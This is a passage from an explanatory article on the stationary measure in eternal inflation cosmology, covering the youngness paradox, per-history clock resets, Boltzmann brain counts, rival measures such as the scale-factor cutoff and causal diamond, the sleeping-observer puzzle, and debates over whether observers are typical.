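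The last attempt uses only the time of an observation, not its content. It traces each observation back to the wall of its pocket universe, the boundary with the surrounding vacuum, and counts it once that part of the wall lies before the cutoff. This removes any advantage of living early and reproduces Linde's delays in the two-branch model. However, a wall can be far thicker than the Planck length, and no sharp line separates walls from other arrangements of the fields. The rule also counts observations no matter how late they occur, so it includes the unlimited number of Boltzmann brains that form in old, empty space. Bousso and colleagues found no definition that works, but they allow that one may exist.

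### Resetting the clock for each history

Linde and colleagues replied in a 2008 paper that Bousso and colleagues had applied the steps in the wrong order. Bousso and colleagues had grouped all regions with the same temperature and then reset one clock for the whole group. Linde and colleagues argued that one must first reset the clock separately for each distinguishable outcome of cosmic evolution, and only then add up the outcomes that share a temperature.

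To show what counts as a distinguishable outcome, Linde and colleagues follow one point in space through slow roll. During each interval $1/H$, a quantum jump moves the field either along its roll, which they write as 1, or against it, which they write as 0. The history of the point becomes a string such as 10010111. A jump that happens $n$ e-folds before the end of inflation makes a region of size $H^{-1}e^n$ slightly less dense than its surroundings if the digit is 1, or denser if it is 0. Earlier jumps act on larger scales and later ones on smaller scales, so none of them can erase this density difference. Different strings therefore lead to different arrangements of matter.

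Each string also has a definite duration and a definite growth of volume. The effect of the order of operations is easiest to see in symbols, though these are not the paper's own. Let history $s$ have probability $w_s$, volume growth $v_s$ and delay $\Delta t_s$. Its share in the equal-time count is proportional to $w_s v_s \exp(-3H_{\max}\Delta t_s)$. If one resets each history and then sums over those that end at temperature $T$, the result is

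$$P(T) \propto \sum_{s \to T} w_s v_s.$$

If one groups the histories first and gives them a common delay $\Delta t(T)$, the result is

$$P(T) \propto e^{3H_{\max}\Delta t(T)}\sum_{s \to T} w_s v_s\, e^{-3H_{\max}\Delta t_s}.$$

The second expression still gives far more weight to histories that reach $T$ quickly. The first assigns only 10 billion years to a cold spot at 10 billion years, so nothing offsets its small probability $w_s$, and most people who see 2.7 K are ordinary observers at about 13.7 billion years.

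### What counts as a distinguishable history

This reply restores additivity because it defines the probability of "1 or 2" as the sum over the histories that lead to either outcome, which equals $P_1 + P_2$. But the rule now needs a preferred list of elementary histories, and the answer can depend on that list.

The following example is inferred from the formulas and does not appear in the literature cited here. Suppose two histories have equal values of $w_s v_s$, but one lasts $10/H_{\max}$ longer. As separate entries on the list, they contribute two equal shares. If they form a single entry, its clock starts with the faster history, and the slower one adds only $e^{-30}$ of a share. Merging them therefore nearly halves their combined weight relative to everything else, whereas merging histories of equal duration changes nothing. So the list must be fine enough that all histories within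 an entry last equally long, to within a small fraction of $1/H_{\max}$.

Linde and colleagues call their strings a gross simplification and propose shorter time steps and jumps of varying size. They do not show that the probabilities converge as the division gets finer. They also consider a coarser rule that counts outcomes as distinguishable only if someone could verify them by direct measurement. By the argument above, such a rule could give different probabilities. They leave eternal inflation on a smooth slope to later work.

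If $H_{\max}$ is at the Planck scale, an error of one Planck time in a delay changes a probability ratio by a factor of about $e^3$, or 20. A temperature reading that takes one second lasts nearly $2 \times 10^{43}$ Planck times. If one type of observation enters the count at the start of the reading but has its delay measured to the end, its probability is wrong by a factor of more than $e^{10^{43}}$. A defender can answer that nobody has to know the delay, because it cancels as long as the same event fixes both the count and the clock. That seems algebraically right, but the rule must then specify the event exactly, and average temperatures and walls are not exact enough.

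Neither group discusses a further difficulty. If every history has its own clock, and that clock runs until the observation, the rule gives each observation the same weight however late it happens. For pocket universes that form directly from the fastest vacuum, this is equivalent to tracing observations back to the wall, which brought back the Boltzmann brain problem. Linde and colleagues avoid this by treating the brains in a given vacuum as one type with one onset. That may be defensible, since one stretch of old, empty space looks much like another. But the rule then divides ordinary histories more finely than Boltzmann brains, and the 2008 paper gives no general criterion for how finely to divide.

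Linde and Noorbala restated the idea in 2010 as synchronisation by a physical process, such as starting each region's clock when stars begin to form there. This is easier to picture, but star formation alone would not pass the temperature test. Stars begin to form at about the same age throughout our kind of pocket universe, so using them would shift all the clocks equally and leave later observers as badly outnumbered as before. Linde and Noorbala say only that the 2008 investigation "suggests" the measure is free of the paradox.

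Freivogel, who co-wrote the original objection, said in his 2011 review that he had not been able to extract from the work of Linde and his collaborators a relatively simple, well-defined modification that agrees with observation. This is weaker than saying that the measure fails, and it is fair, because the rule's central term, "distinguishable", has only been illustrated in a simplified model. More recent work has not settled the matter. *Hierarchies from Landscape Probability Gradients and Critical Boundaries* adopts the measure as one that "is argued to be free of the youngness paradox", and explains the cancellation for pocket universes of different ages without including fluctuations.

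### Experiments that take different times

The youngness paradox also arises in laboratory experiments. Under the proper-time cutoff, observers who see an unstable particle decay early greatly outnumber those who see it decay late, so every unstable particle should seem to decay almost immediately.

Linde and colleagues check that the reset prevents this. Suppose an experiment has outcomes 1 and 2 with ordinary probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, and lasts $\delta t_1$ or $\delta t_2$ depending on the outcome. All the experiments begin a time $t_0$ after inflation ends, in pocket universes of one type $j$. Observers have seen outcome 1 by the cutoff time $t$ only where inflation ended at least $t_0 + \delta t_1$ earlier. New volume grows as $\exp(3H_{\max}t)$, so the number of these observers is

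$$n_1 \propto p_1\,e^{3H_{\max}(t - t_0 - \delta t_1)}.$$

The same formula holds for outcome 2, so the quicker outcome gains an advantage of $\exp(3H_{\max}|\delta t_1 - \delta t_2|)$. The reset treats $\delta t_1$ and $\delta t_2$ as onset delays and cancels it exactly:

$$\frac{n_1}{n_2}\,e^{3H_{\max}(\delta t_1 - \delta t_2)} = \frac{p_1}{p_2}.$$

The result holds only within one type of pocket universe. If one averages over all types, the decay rate depends on the whole landscape of vacua.

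In an appendix, Linde and colleagues question whether a measure should have to pass this test. Finding oneself in a certain kind of pocket universe is a first observation, with no earlier experience to take into account, whereas an observer who runs an experiment already knows a good deal about her surroundings. In quantum mechanics, that knowledge changes the state from which one calculates, so it may be a mistake to apply the original multiverse distribution again. They compare this possible mistake to Stephen Hawking's former claim that time's arrow would reverse in a contracting universe, which they trace to a similar neglect of the observer. On this view, one should predict proton decay from local physics alone.

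Bousso, Freivogel and colleagues (2010) take the opposite position in *Eternal inflation predicts that time will end*. They reason that a laboratory experiment is one kind of observation, so a rule that covers all observations must also cover experiments and reproduce the quantum-mechanical probabilities as a special case.

Their paper also contains the first published account of a puzzle that Guth had described to them. Guth and Vanchurin (2011) give a version with two sleepers in *Eternal Inflation, Global Time Cutoff Measures, and a Probability Paradox*. An experimenter tosses a fair coin to decide which of them will sleep for a minute and which for an hour. One of them wakes without knowing how long he has slept. How likely is it that he had the short nap?

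The coin suggests one half. But a cutoff includes an awakening from a long nap only if the experiment began at least an hour before the cutoff, whereas a minute is enough for a short nap. If the number of experiments grows by a factor $Z$ in 59 minutes, the probability of the short nap is

$$\frac{Z}{Z+1}.$$

With the growth time of $10^{-38}$ seconds that Guth and Vanchurin mention for the proper-time cutoff, $Z$ is about $\exp(3.5 \times 10^{41})$, and the sleeper should be practically certain that he slept for a minute. With scale-factor time, $Z$ exceeds 1 by about one part in $10^{14}$. If he goes back to sleep without learning how long he slept and wakes just over an hour after the toss, the probability returns to one half.

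Bousso and colleagues conclude from the puzzle that the cutoff must be a real end of time. The sleeper's odds can change only if he learns something, and he learns nothing by waking if everyone is sure to wake. If time can end during the nap, he learns on waking that it did not, which raises the probability that his nap was short.

Vanchurin, who also co-wrote the 2008 paper, and Guth think that time can go on forever. Every experiment produces one short sleeper and one long sleeper, but the short sleepers wake sooner. Listing the same infinite set by when sleepers wake instead of when they fall asleep changes the proportions, just as reordering the whole numbers changes the fraction that are odd. Guth and Vanchurin call this effect time-delay bias. The odds also depend on when the experiment ends. They are $Z$ to 1 if it ends when the sleeper wakes, and 1 to 1 if it ends an hour after the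 toss in both cases. Guth and Vanchurin claim that such a measure is consistent, but not that it is correct.

*Lectures on Naturalness, String Landscape and Multiverse* (2020) presents the puzzle as an argument against any measure that uses a geometric cutoff. None of these works applies it to the stationary measure, but the result follows from the 2008 derivation. With $p_1 = p_2 = 1/2$ and delays of a minute and an hour, the reset gives each sleeper a probability of one half on waking, and time does not have to end. This assumes that short and long naps are distinguishable outcomes with separate clocks, but a sleeper who has just woken cannot tell them apart. If the two awakenings counted as one type until he looked at a clock, they would share one onset delay, and the odds would be $Z$ to 1 again.

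## Comparison with rival measures and the assumption that we are typical

The number of Boltzmann brains the stationary measure counts also depends on which events are timed from the same starting point. Linde and colleagues get a very low number and present it as an advantage over rival measures, which avoid Boltzmann brains only if every vacuum meets a strict condition.

### The main rivals

The scale-factor cutoff counts everything that happens before space has expanded by a given amount, and lets that amount grow without limit. It avoids the youngness paradox because fast-expanding vacua get no extra weight for expanding faster, but its definition becomes awkward wherever matter clumps together. Freivogel complains that working out the present scale-factor time would require knowing in detail how freely falling particles move around our galaxy.

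Raphael Bousso's causal diamond measure counts only the events that one observer's path through spacetime can affect and be affected by. It draws on the study of black holes, where physicists reached false conclusions by applying an approximate theory to regions that cannot exchange signals. The count is finite for any path of finite length, so the measure needs no cutoff in time. But a typical path passes through only a finite number of vacua before it ends, and the result depends on where the path starts.

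The causal diamond and scale-factor cutoff measures have more in common than their definitions suggest. If the path that defines the causal diamond starts in the longest-lived vacuum with positive energy, the measure gives the same probabilities as a certain cutoff applied to the whole universe. The scale-factor cutoff is roughly equivalent to counting events within a fixed physical volume around the same path. Of the measures in his 2011 review, Freivogel thought only these two still agreed with observation, though both tend to predict a negative vacuum energy and ours is positive.

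Winitzki, one of the stationary measure's developers, proposed a third rival, the "reheating-volume" measure, in *A volume-weighted measure for eternal inflation* (2008). Most inflating patches go on to produce an infinite volume of hot space, but by rare chance a few stop inflating everywhere and leave a finite volume. Winitzki keeps only those few, works out what share of the final volume has each property, and then lets that volume grow without limit. The measure does not use a time coordinate. A late end to inflation brings no advantage, because he compares only patches with the same final volume and a long delay requires an improbable fluctuation.

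### The estimate for Boltzmann brains

Under the scale-factor and causal diamond measures, Boltzmann brains dominate if any vacuum in the landscape lasts too long. To avoid this, every vacuum must decay faster than it produces them.

Freivogel thought that, as far as anyone knew, the string theory landscape met this condition. Linde and Noorbala are less confident. If each unexplored vacuum has an even chance of meeting it, the chance that all of them do is exponentially small. This estimate treats the vacua as independent, but a general reason for fast decay would apply to all of them.

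Linde and colleagues estimate the rate at which brains of mass $M$ appear at temperature $T$ as

$$\Gamma^{BB} \sim \exp\left(-\frac{M}{T}\right),$$

in units where the speed of light and Boltzmann's constant are 1. For a brain of 100 kilograms in our vacuum, once it is empty, this gives about $\exp(-10^{70})$. The best conditions come much earlier, when the universe is at about 300 K and the rate is roughly $\exp(-10^{40})$. At much higher temperatures the brains would be "born brain-dead", and at lower ones they are exponentially rarer.

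In the stationary regime, the total number of brains grows as $\exp(3H_{\max}t)$, and so does the number of ordinary observers. Brains that form late therefore earn no reward that builds up over time. What matters is how much volume each kind has when it enters the stationary regime:

$$\frac{n_{\text{brain}}}{n_{\text{ordinary}}} \sim \Gamma^{BB}\left(\frac{T_{\text{ordinary}}}{T_{\text{brain}}}\right)^3.$$

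The temperatures are those at the two onsets, about 3 K and 300 K. They give a volume factor of $10^{-6}$, which is negligible next to $\exp(-10^{40})$.

The result also holds under a broader definition of a brain. If any computer that runs the right program counts, in any vacuum, Boltzmann brains could form at a rate as high as $\exp(-10^{20})$. Ordinary observers still outnumber them under the stationary measure if the fastest-expanding vacuum tunnels to at least one habitable vacuum with a probability above $\exp(-10^{20})$. Under rival measures, a single vacuum can be enough for Boltzmann brains to outnumber ordinary observers.

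### One clock for all the brains

The appendix to the 2008 paper derives the brain count more carefully. Suppose that brains appear once a pocket universe of type $j$ has reached age $\delta t$. The volume that old keeps growing at the local net rate $3\tilde{H}_j$, which is the expansion rate $3H_j$ minus the total decay rate. In proper time, the ratio of brains to new volume after the reset is

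$$\frac{n_{\text{brain}}}{Q_j} = \frac{\Gamma^{BB}_j}{3H_{\max} - 3\tilde{H}_j}\exp(3\tilde{H}_j\,\delta t).$$

If the vacuum expands faster than it decays, this ratio increases exponentially with $\delta t$. Linde and colleagues keep the ratio small by using a single onset time for all the brains in a vacuum, which fixes $\delta t$. The following test is an inference from their formula, not an objection they discuss.

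Suppose that brains of different ages count as different types, each with its own clock, just as histories that end at different temperatures did. The growth of volume then outweighs the factor $\exp(-10^{70})$ once $3\tilde{H}_j\,\delta t$ reaches $10^{70}$, which takes about $10^{80}$ years in our vacuum. Brains older than that outnumber ordinary observers, and adding up all later ages gives an infinite total. This could be avoided only if our vacuum decayed faster than it expands, which means within several billion years on average. The condition for the rival measures is far easier to meet because it allows exponentially longer lifetimes.

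A single clock prevents this because very old pocket universes are rare at any given time. The equal-time count suppresses brains of age $\delta t$ by a factor of $\exp[-(3H_{\max} - 3\tilde{H}_j)\,\delta t]$, and a clock set by the earliest brains preserves nearly all of this suppression. The late brains are negligible because of the same bias towards young pocket universes that the measure removes from temperature readings.

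Linde and colleagues' definition of a Boltzmann brain weakens the defence that all stretches of empty space are alike, because it includes a galaxy that fluctuates into existence with observers and background radiation. Those observers could measure temperatures and keep records as varied as ours, so it is hard to see why they should all share one clock.

### From finite to eternal inflation

Linde and Noorbala tested four measures differently, by applying them to a universe where no measure is necessary. They took the two-branch model and removed the barriers, so that the field simply falls to one side or the other. Space is finite, for example a three-dimensional torus, and both final vacua have a small negative energy density, so every region eventually collapses. The total number of galaxies is therefore finite and can be counted directly. The table shows the ratio of galaxies on the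 longer branch to galaxies on the shorter one, where $\Delta N$ is the number of extra e-folds and $H_s$ is the Hubble rate during slow roll. It neglects the decay rate of the parent vacuum.

| Measure | Non-eternal inflation | Eternal inflation |
|---|---|---|
| Proper time | $e^{3\Delta N}$ | $\exp[3(1 - H_{\max}/H_s)\Delta N]$ |
| Scale factor | $e^{3\Delta N}$ | 1 |
| Causal diamond | $e^{3\Delta N}$ if inflation is short, 1 if it is long | 1 |
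| Stationary | $e^{3\Delta N}$ | $e^{3\Delta N}$ |

In the earlier example with ten extra e-folds, when inflation becomes eternal, the ratio drops from $e^{30}$ to $e^{-270}$ under the proper-time measure and to 1 under the scale-factor measure. Only the stationary measure gives the same ratio whether or not inflation is eternal.

The causal diamond behaves differently because its size when galaxies form depends on how far light has travelled since inflation ended, not on how long inflation lasted. If inflation was short, the whole universe fits inside the diamond, and the measure counts every galaxy. After long inflation, the diamond contains only a tiny part of the universe, and that part is the same size on both branches.

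Linde and Noorbala concede that the jumps do not necessarily count against the other measures, which physicists designed for eternal inflation. The test seems fairly weak. A time cutoff that goes to infinity will include every galaxy in a finite universe, so the two time cutoffs were bound to produce the agreement in the first column. In the infinite case, the proportions depend on the order of counting, as they do with odd and even numbers, and they need not match a finite total. A supporter of the causal diamond can also reject the benchmark, because that measure differs from the full count even in a finite universe if inflation lasts long enough.

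### The reward for long inflation

The factor $e^{3N}$ gives more weight to longer inflation, which stretches space until any curvature is too small to detect. A measure with this factor therefore predicts a flat universe, and observations agree with increasing precision. Linde and colleagues add that this weighting explains why we should expect inflation in our past even if it is improbable and requires a finely tuned model.

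But the weight the measure gives to longer inflation has no obvious upper limit. A hundred extra e-folds multiply the volume by $e^{300}$, or about $10^{130}$. If the landscape contains ever flatter slopes, most observers should live where inflation lasted extremely long, even if life is very rare per unit volume there. In some models, a flatter slope also changes $Q$, the strength of the initial density variations from which galaxies grew. The measure may then predict a value of $Q$ that barely allows observers to exist, whereas the value we observe is well within the range that allows them. Cosmologists call this the Q catastrophe. Linde and colleagues do not know whether it is a real problem, because it depends on which kinds of inflation string theory allows, and they point to several proposed solutions.

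Garriga and Vilenkin (2012), in *Watchers of the multiverse*, show how hard it is to remove the reward without causing a problem elsewhere. They imagine an endless path through spacetime, the "watcher", which continues through collapsing regions because each collapse ends in a bounce. The probability of an event depends on how often the watcher passes through it. Suppose a long story begins with a small patch at the start of slow roll and ends with a measurement after inflation. If the story counts whenever the watcher passes through any part of it, the watcher usually passes through the beginning, and the number of measurements that follow is proportional to $e^{3N}$, which leads to the Q catastrophe.

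If only the end of the story counts, the factor $e^{3N}$ cancels because expansion has carried most of the measurements away from the watcher. But the same dilution makes an hour's sleep less likely to count than a minute's, so Guth and Vanchurin's puzzle returns. Garriga and Vilenkin choose this option because the bias is mild, though they report Ken Olum's objection that probabilities should not change unless one learns something new. The stationary measure instead keeps $e^{3N}$, and it gives the sleeper even odds if the two naps have separate clocks.

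### Universes with different numbers of observers

Giving more weight to larger volumes assumes that we are more likely to find ourselves where there are more observers. Philosophers distinguish two versions of this idea. Under the self-sampling assumption, one reasons as if one were drawn at random from all the relevant observers who actually exist. Under the self-indication assumption, one's own existence also favours hypotheses with more observers, in proportion to their number.

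Freivogel gives an example in which they disagree. God flips a fair coin and makes one Earth if it lands heads, or two Earths far apart if it lands tails. How likely is it that another Earth exists? Self-sampling alone gives 1/2, because we would find ourselves on an Earth either way. Freivogel's answer is 2/3. He lists the possible Earths with their probabilities and applies typicality to the whole list, which agrees with self-indication:

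$$\frac{\frac{1}{2}\times 2}{\frac{1}{2}\times 1 + \frac{1}{2}\times 2} = \frac{2}{3}.$$

He acknowledges that philosophers dispute this, and he calls the example a version of the Sleeping Beauty problem.

His argument that eternal inflation lies in our past depends on the same choice. If a theory gives eternal inflation any chance of starting, he ignores all outcomes with a finite number of observers, because eternal inflation produces infinitely many. Under self-sampling alone, a 1 per cent chance of eternal inflation would stay at 1 per cent, provided observers like us exist either way.

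Linde's factor of $e^{3N}$ requires only self-sampling, which favours the branch with more observers because both branches exist in the same eternally inflating universe. If the whole universe had to take one branch or the other by chance, the odds would be even under self-sampling, and only self-indication would restore the factor. Linde and Noorbala's finite model avoids the issue by assuming that each branch occupies, on average, half of the original volume.

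### The dispute over typicality

James Hartle and Mark Srednicki reject the random draw altogether. In the account that Bousso and colleagues give of their view, what matters is whether a theory makes it likely that some laboratory, somewhere, gets the result we got. If a result has probability $\epsilon$ in each of $L$ laboratories, this likelihood is

$$1 - (1 - \epsilon)^L.$$

If ten million laboratories each have a one-in-a-million chance of getting a result, the probability that at least one of them gets it is more than 99.99 per cent. Seeing that result would then be almost no evidence against a theory that gives it a low probability in any one laboratory.

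Bousso and colleagues reply that this would put an end to experimental science, because nobody knows how many laboratories there are. Even building a second laboratory would be a mistake, since it would weaken the evidence from both. They admit that there is no direct evidence for typicality, and that nobody picked our laboratory from a set. They defend the assumption on the grounds that science has succeeded by relying on it. This is somewhat circular, because it assumes that our own record of success is typical of what happens elsewhere. Even so, rejecting the assumption would be worse in an eternally inflating universe. $L$ is infinite there and every possible result occurs somewhere, so no observation could count against a theory that allows it.

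The probabilities may not exist at all. Freivogel says this is the obvious conclusion if one uses only the approximate theory of gravity that physicists use to describe eternal inflation, because nothing in that theory singles out a way to compare the infinities. He hopes a full quantum theory of gravity will supply one.

### One set of observers or several

The assumption that we are typical fits an ordinary time cutoff well, because one can pick an observer at random from all those up to time $t$. The stationary measure uses a different cutoff time for each type of observer, but one can still list the observers of each type $i$ up to time $\Delta t_i + u$, with the same $u$ for all types. A random pick from this combined list reproduces Linde's formula.

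But the division into types determines who is on the list. Two observers may have exactly the same data at the same moment, yet only one may be included, because their regions have different histories that neither can detect. The division also causes the failure of addition that Bousso and colleagues found. Linde and colleagues restore addition by fixing the division in advance, but this does not explain why a random draw should respect that particular division.

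The list is more natural in the simplest case, where all pocket universes form directly from the fastest vacuum. Resetting a clock for each history then amounts to listing everyone who ever lives in a pocket universe that formed before a common time, so nobody's place on the list depends on a label. But, as with tracing observations back to the wall, the list includes an unlimited number of Boltzmann brains. So the version of the measure that is most clearly a random draw from one set of observers is also the version in which the brains dominate. This too is an inference, and it suggests that the low brain count and the appeal to typicality do not fit together well.

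A defender of Linde's measure could drop the assumption that we are randomly drawn from a set of observers, and treat the measure as a set of prior weights on cosmic histories. Vanchurin moves in this direction in *Dynamical systems of eternal inflation* (2012). He suspects that the paradoxes arise because cosmologists assign probabilities to local states rather than to whole trajectories, and he uses the mathematics of chaotic systems to look for a natural measure on trajectories. He also objects that physicists often choose scale-factor time only because it gives acceptable predictions. Weighting histories would avoid the question of which observers to include in the draw, but the weights would need a new justification, since the argument for $e^{3N}$ was that a larger volume contains more observers to be drawn from.

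### Later use of the measure

Particle physicists have mostly used the stationary measure as a tool. *Self-Organised Localisation* studies fields whose values set quantities such as the mass of the Higgs particle, and argues that the growth of volume during inflation pushes these fields towards critical points between two phases. It gives two examples of how to avoid the youngness paradox, the stationary measure and the scale-factor cutoff. Either works for the field that drives inflation, because the fields being studied barely affect when inflation ends. The distribution of the studied fields still depends on volume weighting, and the push towards critical points disappears if one applies scale-factor time to them exactly.

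*Hierarchies from Landscape Probability Gradients and Critical Boundaries* assumes the measure to explain why the Higgs mass is so small. A vacuum has less volume the more tunnelling steps separate it from the fastest-expanding one. In the proposed model, this gradient in volume pushes the Higgs mass towards its observed value, where the structure of the landscape changes. Oleksii Matsedonskyi, who wrote the paper, says he is not arguing for one measure over another, and he works out a second version with a local measure. Neither paper tests how the measure treats temperature variations or Boltzmann brains.

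Volume weighting is still used, but its predictions can conflict with observation. *Eternal inflation near inflection points* considers models in which a flat stretch of the potential produces black holes in the early universe. The flat stretch can also make inflation eternal inside some of those black holes, and the regions hidden there eventually contain most of the volume. Under volume weighting, most observers should then live in regions barely smooth enough to form a planet like the Earth, with matter spread very unevenly on larger scales. This contradicts what we see, but the paper leaves open whether it rules out the models, because one may deny that we are random observers in a simple volume-weighted sense.
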